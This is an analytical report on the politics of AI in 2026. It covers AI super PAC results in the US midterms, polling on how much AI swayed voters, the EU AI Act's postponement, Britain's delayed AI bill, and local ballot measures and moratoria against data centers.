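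The table covers the contested November races that *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists for three AI groups. Some of the spending took place in the primaries.

| Group | Race | What it did | Outcome in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | South Carolina Senate | Backed Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina 1st district | Backed Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Lost |
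| Public First | Colorado 8th district | Opposed Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Public First | Alabama 2nd district | Backed Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Lost |
| Public First | Nebraska Senate | Backed Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Won |
| Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Michigan Senate | Backed the Republicans | All four lost |

Public First has the best record of the three, but the candidates' party explains the results better than AI policy does. Every losing candidate was a Republican in a strongly Democratic year, including Marques, who lost despite Public First's spending. In Colorado, Public First succeeded by opposing a Republican. With so few races, the difference between the networks could easily be luck.

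Overall win rates are even less informative, because a super PAC can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future modelled itself on. Fairshake advertised a success rate of roughly 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats.

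That choice is some evidence of how the industry judged public opinion. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, so it had not run out of money for contested races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. But backing candidates in safe seats is also a cheap way to gain access to future members of Congress, which would have been attractive whatever voters thought. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

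South Carolina is the most plausible case of a candidate losing a Senate seat because of AI. Graham received between $4.1 million and $4.8 million of AI money, depending on the count, and her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Advertisements accused Graham of caring more about the president's data center than about the cost of living. However, Democrats also took the Senate seat in Kansas, another Republican state, where AI groups had spent only $81,000. A national swing large enough to win Kansas could also have won South Carolina without the data center attacks.

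Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes the broader claim that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from sceptic to booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87%) were boosters. That figure supports the claim only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. Most of the losers also held competitive seats, which are the most likely to be lost in a bad year for the party.

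### The 1% who said AI drove their vote

After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. "AI was literally the bottom option at one percent," its founder, Brent Buchanan, said at a Newsweek event (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

In an electorate of 1,000 that would otherwise split 500 to 500, one per cent is ten voters. If AI moved all ten from the Republican to the Democrat, the Democrat would win 510 to 490, a margin of two points. That is enough to decide only a very close race. The real effect was probably smaller, since some of the ten would have voted the same way anyway.

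AI could have been the top issue for slightly more voters in the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, but not many. About four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined. Most voters in the survey also appeared exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), which suggests why Republicans lost.

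In CBS News exit polls, data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says they were not the most crucial issue. The CBS and Cygnal polls seem to conflict but can both be right, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason for her vote. Concern about data centers also overlaps with concern about the economy. Someone who blames a data center for her electricity bill may tell Cygnal that prices decided her vote and tell CBS that data centers were a major factor.

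CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their own area but still predominantly voted for Republican candidates. They behaved like Maria, who wanted AI safety tests but voted based on grocery prices. On the same day, voters sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. A ballot measure lets people act on one concern without voting against their party, so it can show opposition that doesn't appear in congressional results.

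Polls before the election gave politicians no clear guidance on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll, AI was the only issue on which Republicans led in trust, and their lead was small (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. Blue Rose Research, cited by Rogelberg in June, found that AI had gained importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

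Some politicians had more reason to fear where opinion was heading than its current effect on votes. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both grown more sceptical of data centers as the election approached, though he had not seen their private polling. The Texas governor, Greg Abbott, lost anyway. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A party can act on that answer even though few of its voters were thinking about AI when they voted.

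Investors seem to have expected politicians to act. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) connects this loss with the coming Democratic majorities. Shareholders may also have been worried about taxes or other policies unrelated to AI.

### Trump between September and November

Trump's statements on the dangers of AI changed several times in the ten weeks around the election.

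| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 14 | Trump calls the fear that AI will destroy the world a hoax |
| September 28 | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved a model after safety tests |
| October 4 | Trump announces a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" |
| October 7–8 | Two polls show widespread worry about AI and dissatisfaction with the government's response |
| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms that it has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI |
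| October 21 | Emergency fixes appear for two critical flaws in PHP, a language used by much of the web |
| November 3 | Republicans lose both chambers of Congress |
| Early November | Trump says "I don't mind guardrails" |
| November 19 | Trump tells foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" |

In September Trump wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, 2026, *Truth Social posts*). He also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said that he was a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Twenty days later he created an AI task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

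The polls most often cited alongside this reversal came too late to cause it. Reuters/Ipsos published its survey on October 7, three days after the announcement. Its main finding, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), was that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations. The AP-NORC poll appeared on October 8. Labow reports that eight in ten of its respondents wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

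The White House could have learned the same thing earlier. On September 22 Rasmussen had found nearly two-thirds of voters in favour of regulating AI, and parties do their own private polling. The announcement also came 30 days before an election that Republicans were in danger of losing. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. A purely technical response to a security threat would have been less likely to include churches, which have no special knowledge of how to secure an AI model but have many of Trump's voters as members.

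Security is the main rival explanation, and the choice of an intelligence chief to lead the task force fits it well. By June, when AI was still a priority for few voters, Politico had already noticed that the White House was taking a greater interest in regulating frontier models. On September 28, six days before the task force, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The PHP flaws, which The Next Web says researchers found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, came too late to explain the task force but could have contributed to the remark about guardrails.

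Trump also heard from the industry. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) notes that he announced the task force a few days after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies. Some of those companies were no longer asking him not to regulate them. By June OpenAI supported mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, so Trump would have had a reason to soften his language even if he had listened only to OpenAI.

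Competition with China can't explain why Trump's tone changed, because he cited it before, during and after the change, though it helps explain why he conceded so little. The task force's purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Reuters reported that he accepted guardrails in November on condition that they did not leave the United States far behind China.

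Trump's return to tougher language on November 19 is weak evidence that he had softened it only for the election. Bloomberg reported that he was addressing foreign leaders and that he said in the same speech that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management. American presidents of both parties often resist making commitments to foreign leaders, and a person can accept some guardrails while opposing "robust regulation". Electoral worry probably influenced when Trump changed his tone and whom he promised to consult, but security concerns inside the government had started earlier and would have given him a reason to act even without an election.

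### What the administration actually did

None of Trump's four statements required an AI company to do anything. The new task force had a broad aim, and its creation did not limit what developers could train or release. The Senate's September draft included a stronger form of federal control, the power to block unsafe models, but Congress had not passed it.

The FTC's investigation did place legal demands on the companies, since they can't simply ignore a subpoena. CBS News reported that the commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later in October and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs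 and changes to the design of its models.

But the FTC had begun the investigation in the summer, before Trump called AI risk a hoax, so his October change of tone cannot have caused it. The investigation used the commission's existing powers and created no general rule for AI developers. Worried voters who wanted the federal government to be tougher on AI companies could cite the subpoenas as progress, but the commission was also trying to override some of the rules their states had passed.

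## Laws delayed outside the United States

Four in five Europeans told pollsters in early 2026 that AI development should be carefully regulated. That July, the European Union postponed some of the main duties in its AI Act, which it had passed two years earlier. Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but its ministers had not introduced one by the end of 2025.

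### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act in 2021 that sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. A program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, while a spam filter does not. Large language models did not fit this scheme because the same model can do both jobs. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) credits the chapter on general-purpose models to the European Parliament and the Council of national governments, which amended the proposal.

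The position the Council adopted six days after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 already extended the Act to general-purpose AI. Governments had been discussing such wording since late 2021, so ChatGPT cannot have first prompted them to take up the subject. But the Council left most of the details for later. The Parliament settled its position in June 2023, after months of news about chatbots and open letters warning of AI's dangers, and it gave developers of large models specific duties. That autumn France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups such as France's Mistral.

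The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The alarm of 2023 probably made these rules stricter and harder to drop, but the EU would probably have had some rules for general-purpose AI anyway. As with the American state bills of 2023, the timing doesn't show whether legislators were responding to their voters or to their own alarm.

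### What the digital omnibus postponed

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify several of the EU's digital laws. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, explains that the Commission wanted the rules for high-risk systems to start once technical standards were ready, or by a set date for each group of systems at the latest. The Council and the Parliament dropped the link to the standards and made those latest dates the fixed start dates.

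| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems used on their own, for example in hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products that already have safety rules | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
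| Ban on systems that generate sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent | None | December 2, 2026 |

The Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). In March it had backed its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45. The amendments took effect on July 27 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)), six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

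The omnibus did not change the duties that frontier developers have as makers of general-purpose models. The delay mostly helps companies that build or use AI for particular high-stakes purposes, although a frontier developer that sells a hiring tool would also benefit. Supervision of frontier developers became stronger in one respect. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office now has sole authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can carry out on-site inspections.

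### Who asked for the delay and who opposed it

The technology industry openly asked for a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the industry's submissions. The trade association CCIA, whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, said delaying the Act should be "the first priority". DIGITALEUROPE, another trade association, wanted the high-risk rules to apply no sooner than 12 months after the standards appeared. Meta wanted the whole Act paused. The digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying had grown from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

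The Commission's proposal overlaps with what companies asked for, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, treat this as evidence of influence. But groups with quite different interests took a similar position. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the deadlines tied to the standards. The EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, an opinion from the EU's advisory committee of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, also supported this. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, lists Poland and Denmark among the governments that favoured deregulation.

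Civil society groups opposed the omnibus from the start. Shortly before the Commission published it, trade unions, campaigners and public-interest groups signed a letter demanding that the Commission stop any attempt to reopen the AI Act. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and several other changes. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that monitors the financial industry, warned in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that a biased model could deny someone a loan without them knowing. After negotiators agreed on the final text in May, Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), a joint statement with eight other organisations, urged the Parliament and governments to reject it.

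The critics did not prevent the delay, but the final law was closer to what they wanted on two other points. The Commission had proposed that companies should no longer have to list a system in a public database if they judged it not to be high-risk. It had also proposed loosening the conditions for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to correct bias in AI systems. The final law keeps a simplified registration duty and allows such use of personal data only when "strictly necessary". Campaigners, the EU's data protection authorities and a European doctors' association had all asked for the registration duty to be restored, so it is hard to say whose objections influenced the outcome.

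### The case for waiting

The best argument for the delay is that the standards did not exist. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without the standards, it has to work out for itself what "accurate" or "robust" requires and hope that regulators agree. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, two months after the original start date, and the European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the rest were still in development. Many countries were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

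This argument also has support outside the industry. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the longer timeline reasonable. A law that companies cannot interpret may also protect people badly, because careful companies spend money on lawyers while careless ones wait to see whether anyone enforces it.

The argument is weaker as a defence of the particular law that passed. If the Commission had confirmed on January 1, 2027, that the standards were ready, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied six months later, on July 1, under its own proposal. Legislators chose certainty for businesses over the earliest workable date, so under the final law the rules apply on December 2 whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem as before.

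The lack of standards also can't justify the amendments unrelated to them. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) complained that the Commission had bundled an urgent postponement with other amendments, which would force legislators to choose "urgency over quality", and asked for a separate proposal on the dates. The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature", but it estimated that they could save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that would come from replacing companies' duty to train their staff about AI, and between €68 million and €204 million from the new timetable.

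Some critics wanted much more than a delay. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus "only bought (itself) more time". On this view, the EU gave industry more time to comply but did not ease the requirements.

### Britain's missing bill

The British delay came earlier, before there was a bill. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After the party won, the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans, said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but did not name an AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law the next year would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding.

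In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration and feared that the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government said it was still refining its proposals and wanted a law that would not quickly become outdated. By June Kyle was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a further delay of at least a year. At the end of 2025 the government had published neither a bill nor a draft.

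The British public favoured regulation in general. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. But people who find the idea of a law reassuring may not ask for one. Copyright was the AI issue that caused ministers trouble in 2025, because well-known musicians and members of the House of Lords fought the government over it for months. Their campaign probably helped to get copyright into the planned bill, which then took longer to prepare. Activism on one AI issue may have delayed a law on another.

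### Low salience or outside pressure

One explanation for both delays is that majorities wanted regulation but did not care enough to punish politicians for postponing it. The European polls are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it. The European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) reports that 80% favoured careful regulation, in response to a question which specified that this might constrain AI developers. The health technology site HTN reports that 15% took the opposing view. In the same survey, 79% said that digital policy should be a high or very high priority for the EU.

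That 79% is weak evidence of salience, because respondents could call everything a high priority. In the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), conducted in March and April 2026, respondents picked the most important issues facing the EU. The conflict in the Middle East came first with 25%, and rising prices led the list of national issues with 36%. AI was not an answer option, so how it would have ranked is unknown. Neither survey included a question about postponing the high-risk rules. A politician who supported the delay could have cited the Commission's digital survey, in which 74% of respondents wanted the EU to support European companies in developing AI tools.

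The ban on sexual deepfakes is better evidence, because it went into the same law at the same time as the delay. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. Early in 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced nude images of people without their consent, which caused outrage around the world. The Council and the Parliament both added a ban in March and agreed on it by May 7 (Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026)). Legislators acted within months on a harm that people could see, while they postponed rules against less visible harms, such as unfair rejections by a hiring program.

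The two differed in more than public attention. The Grok images would have shocked legislators even if no voter had complained, and few companies had reason to defend systems that produced them. The high-risk rules would have cost thousands of businesses money. The comparison supports the salience explanation, but the difference in cost could also explain the outcome.

The other explanation is that competition and pressure from Washington outweighed public concern. Competition clearly mattered in Brussels. The Commission justified its simplification programme with a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued that excessive regulation was holding European companies back. In October 2025 the heads of the EU's national governments called for further simplification. This worry about competitiveness predates President Trump's second term, so pressure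 from Washington did not create it.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say that the Trump administration backed the industry's "year-long lobby campaign" for a delay. That support may have strengthened the case in Brussels, but the changes do not look like a concession to Washington, because the rules for general-purpose models, which bind American companies most directly, kept their dates. Meta did not get the pause it sought. However, those rules were already in force when the Commission made its proposal, and repealing a rule is harder than postponing one that has not started. The missing standards and Europe's own worries about competitiveness are enough to explain the delay of the high-risk rules. The case for American influence is stronger in Britain, where the Guardian's sources named the Trump administration as a reason for the delay, though those sources were anonymous.

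Low salience and competition are compatible explanations for the delays. Competition gave governments a reason to wait, and low salience meant that waiting carried little political risk. European governments have resisted American trade pressure when their voters cared strongly, as they did about genetically modified crops.

### Who answers when a government asks

Governments also invite the public to comment on AI policy. Niestadt reports that during the Commission's call for evidence on the omnibus, business representatives asked for a new timetable, while citizens and non-governmental organisations disputed the need for one. The Commission published a proposal that included the delay five weeks after the call closed.

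*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three other consultations. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, and Colombia asked about a national plan for adopting AI. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about open models, which anyone can download and modify.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for comments | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine weeks in 2023 | Nine days in 2024 |
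| Replies | 326 | 510, of which 447 public | 73 |
| Share from individuals | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| Share from business | 12% | 30% | 25% |
| Share from universities and researchers | 8% | 15% | 58% |

The Colombian shares are not strictly comparable, because the form sorted people by the sector they worked in. Even in Australia, only about one person in 50,000 replied. The Australian government did the most to reach people, holding a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables. Its consultation also coincided with a public inquiry into the government's unlawful use of an algorithm to demand money from welfare recipients. The NTIA's notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened, and one respondent had trouble finding it.

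Of the three governments, only Australia's documented any effect from public comments. Its interim response, published five months after the consultation closed, linked specific comments to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards, which operated until September 2024. Colombia's ministry said that comments had improved its plan, but it published the final version six days after the comment deadline, with the same structure and no indication of what had changed. In the United States, the head of the NTIA said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns" when it still had six days left to accept comments. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive.

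That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, since an agency can use a comment without recording it. It is also not obvious that governments should follow a few hundred self-selected volunteers. Many of the NTIA's anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and in July 2024 the agency advised against restricting such models for the time being. These commenters got the policy they wanted, whether or not their comments influenced it, but they had asked for fewer restrictions on AI when most Americans wanted more.

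## Local opposition to data centers

Residents of an American town often have more power over a proposed data center than people who submit comments on AI have over government policy. The town or county usually has to approve the building, whereas a government can ignore the comments it invites. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and opposed development in 40 of them (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

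### Why a town can refuse

Opponents of a data center can stop it by blocking any one of the approvals its developer needs, and they don't have to persuade anyone outside the county. Supporters of a national AI law need agreement from the House, usually 60 senators and the president, so opponents can defeat it at any of those three steps. Towns have no say in whether a frontier AI company releases a new model.

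A developer usually has to deal with land-use rules first. If local zoning reserves a site for farms or houses, a board must change the rules or grant an exception. In January, Fortune (2026) described boards trying to work out whether data centers fit their zoning. Some considered waivers or new ordinances, and some places had no zoning. A large project may also need state environmental permits and a connection to the electricity grid. Many developers also want tax breaks or public financing, which officials can refuse.

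In some places, residents can vote on the decision themselves. MultiState, which tracks state and local legislation, distinguishes an initiative, which proposes a new rule, from a referendum, which lets voters overturn a rule that officials have passed. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents submitted 425 signatures to force a referendum, scheduled for December 1, on up to $50 billion in bonds for a data center. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, notes that the vote concerned only the financing and would not directly decide whether the data center got built.

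A few thousand voters can decide these measures. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval before the city creates certain tax districts worth $10 million or more, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). Cities use these districts to pay for development. The measure would have failed if 670 of its supporters had voted against it.

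### What people object to

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans surveyed on March 2–18, 2026 opposed building an AI data center in their area. This includes 48% who were strongly opposed, while only 7% were strongly in favour. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Gallup worded the two questions in parallel, so the comparison is fair. Opposition to nuclear plants has never gone above 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

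Only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, according to a consultancy's report covered by Fortune (2026) in June. Opinions formed without that experience can change with the details of a proposal, as they did in the AI Policy Institute's poll when the alternative to a ban was a data center with mandatory safeguards. But people who expect to live beside a proposed data center care much more, and they are the ones who attend the hearings.

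In April Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned traffic, population growth or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other economic costs. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself.

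Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) argues that losing jobs to AI is one of the main fears behind the opposition, and that people have often overstated the problem of water use. Responses to Gallup's survey give little support to the claim about jobs. Respondents might have given practical reasons because these sound more respectable than a general dislike of AI, but they had less incentive to do so in an anonymous survey than in front of a zoning board.

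### Two Ohio petitions

In Trenton, in southwest Ohio, five residents proposed a city charter amendment banning data center construction. They collected more than twice the signatures they needed, but the city council refused to certify the petition, so they went to court. The Ohio Supreme Court ordered the council to put the amendment to the voters (Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*). The justices agreed unanimously that the council had disregarded the law. The court required a special election within 120 days of certification, in case the amendment missed the November ballot (WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters*, 2026).

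The council's resistance shows that Trenton would not have had to hold a vote without the petition and the lawsuit. The month before, the same court had rejected a similar attempt by the village of Ashville, whose officials said they had already settled a data center deal through emergency legislation.

A statewide petition by Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group, did worse. It sought to amend the state constitution to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which would rule out most modern ones. After the state's ballot board cleared the proposal on April 2, the group had until July 1 to collect 413,487 valid signatures from at least half of Ohio's 88 counties (WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026)). That is about 4,600 a day. The group missed the deadline and now hopes to get the amendment on the 2027 ballot (Henry's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment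 to ban data centers*).

Conserve Ohio also helped local leaders in many towns draft their own measures (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). Ohio voters decided 21 local measures on November 3, all against data centers. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers above 25 megawatts, the same limit as in the failed amendment, while Granville, Piqua and three other communities approved outright bans. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Statewide opinion therefore probably favoured the amendment too, but the volunteers, who could collect a few hundred or a few thousand signatures in a town, could not collect the 413,487 needed statewide.

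The national result of 40 out of 41 doesn't show how American towns in general would vote. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in these contests rejected data center development and that citizens had started more than half of the measures. People organise a petition where they already object to a project, so the towns that voted are not typical. Some measures banned data centers, some paused them or required a later vote, and some only advised local officials. The one contest that went the other way was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down extra reviews for industrial projects.

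### Maine, New York and Texas

State legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and 14 states had proposals for a statewide moratorium, according to *Q1 2026* (2026), a summary by Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition. Maine's legislature passed one of the moratorium proposals, which would have stopped new data centers of 20 megawatts or more until 2027 and set up a council to study their effect on the grid and electricity prices. The governor vetoed it because of one particular project, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026).

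New York's legislature passed its own one-year moratorium in June, covering data centers above 20 megawatts, according to SamSearch's *New York Lawmakers Advance One-Year Moratorium on New Data Center Construction* (2026). On July 14 Governor Hochul signed an executive order with a narrower pause, the first statewide one in the country. It stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits to data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) points out that Hochul described the pause as lasting about a year, but the order has no fixed end date. The pause lasts until the state finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. The order exempts data centers that mainly serve purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education.

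Hochul said the pause would address concerns about rising utility bills and the depletion of natural resources (King (2026), in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*). But the state also had a planning problem. By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, and more than 8 of those gigawatts had joined the queue in 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). A governor might want to study that much new demand even if the public hadn't complained.

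The timing suggests that political pressure also mattered. The requests had been accumulating for more than a year, and Hochul acted a month after legislators sent her a stricter bill. Her order gave opponents a pause and let her set its terms. The legislature's bill would have made a 30-megawatt data center wait, but the order lets it go ahead. Hochul had treated the RAISE Act in much the same way, accepting the legislature's aim but weakening the measures meant to achieve it.

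Some Republicans also became sceptical of data centers. In the summer Greg Abbott, then the governor of Texas, ordered a statewide pause on connecting them to the grid and an audit of projects. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several places that acted before anyone had proposed a data center there. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031, citing its limited water supply. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers a central part of his successful Senate campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers". Candidates in both parties had begun to treat the issue as one that could decide elections, although the briefing found limited evidence that it consistently does.

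### What companies offered, and whether it binds them

Platformer reports that by mid-2026, technology companies were offering to pay for electricity rate increases and covering some of the cost of infrastructure for their data centers. Operators have also promoted closed-loop cooling systems, which recirculate water. Critics reply that even efficient systems can strain local water supplies when an AI campus is large enough, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

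Suppose a utility spends $100 million on power lines and a substation for one data center, and plans to recover the money through the center's bills over 20 years. If the company leaves after six years, having paid $30 million, the utility will probably try to recover the other $70 million from its remaining customers. A public promise to "pay our own way" would not by itself give those customers a claim against the company. A minimum payment required by a contract or a tariff (a set of prices and conditions for every customer of a certain type) would give them one, through the utility.

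Some company pledges are becoming rules. States have considered or adopted rules on how utilities divide the cost of new infrastructure among their customers, according to Data Center Watch's briefing. In Ohio, the utility AEP's special tariff for data centers was under official review in spring 2026 (Ohio State University Farm Office, 2026). A pledge is most likely to last when a regulator or a contract makes it binding, because otherwise the company can drop it once it has its permits.

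Residents seem to discount community benefits that developers offer late. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) examined 46 projects that developers had cancelled, withdrawn or stalled after local opposition. It concluded that late offers consistently fail because communities read them as "concessions, not commitments". But the study left out projects that went ahead, so every offer in it was bound to look like a failure. Carbon Direct also published the study with a guide to help developers manage the risk of local opposition, so it had a commercial reason to recommend that they start earlier.

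### Blocked, delayed or moved

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. This is the most quoted count, and others use narrower definitions.

| Period | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
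| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 25 | Not given |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae (formerly Carbon Direct) | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Most of the projects in the largest totals are probably delayed, not cancelled. Data Center Watch's first report, covering the period to March 2025, counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025). Blocked projects made up 28% of the combined value. In May, Fortune (2026) reported more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, a little over a quarter of Data Center Watch's 75. The two figures come from different counts, and the first measures dollar value while the second measures number of projects,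 but in both, delays were two to three times as large as cancellations.

The announced value also overstates what companies have lost. Smolaks (2026) explains in *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* that cancellations tend to come early, while the developer is still securing land and zoning. At that stage, the company has spent little of the announced billions and can often spend them elsewhere. If a developer gives up on one county and builds the same data center in the next, it has lost some time and money, but a tracker still records a cancellation.

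Local officials evidently expect projects to move. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached nearby towns. If enough places do the same, developers will find it harder to move projects, and delays may turn into lost capacity.

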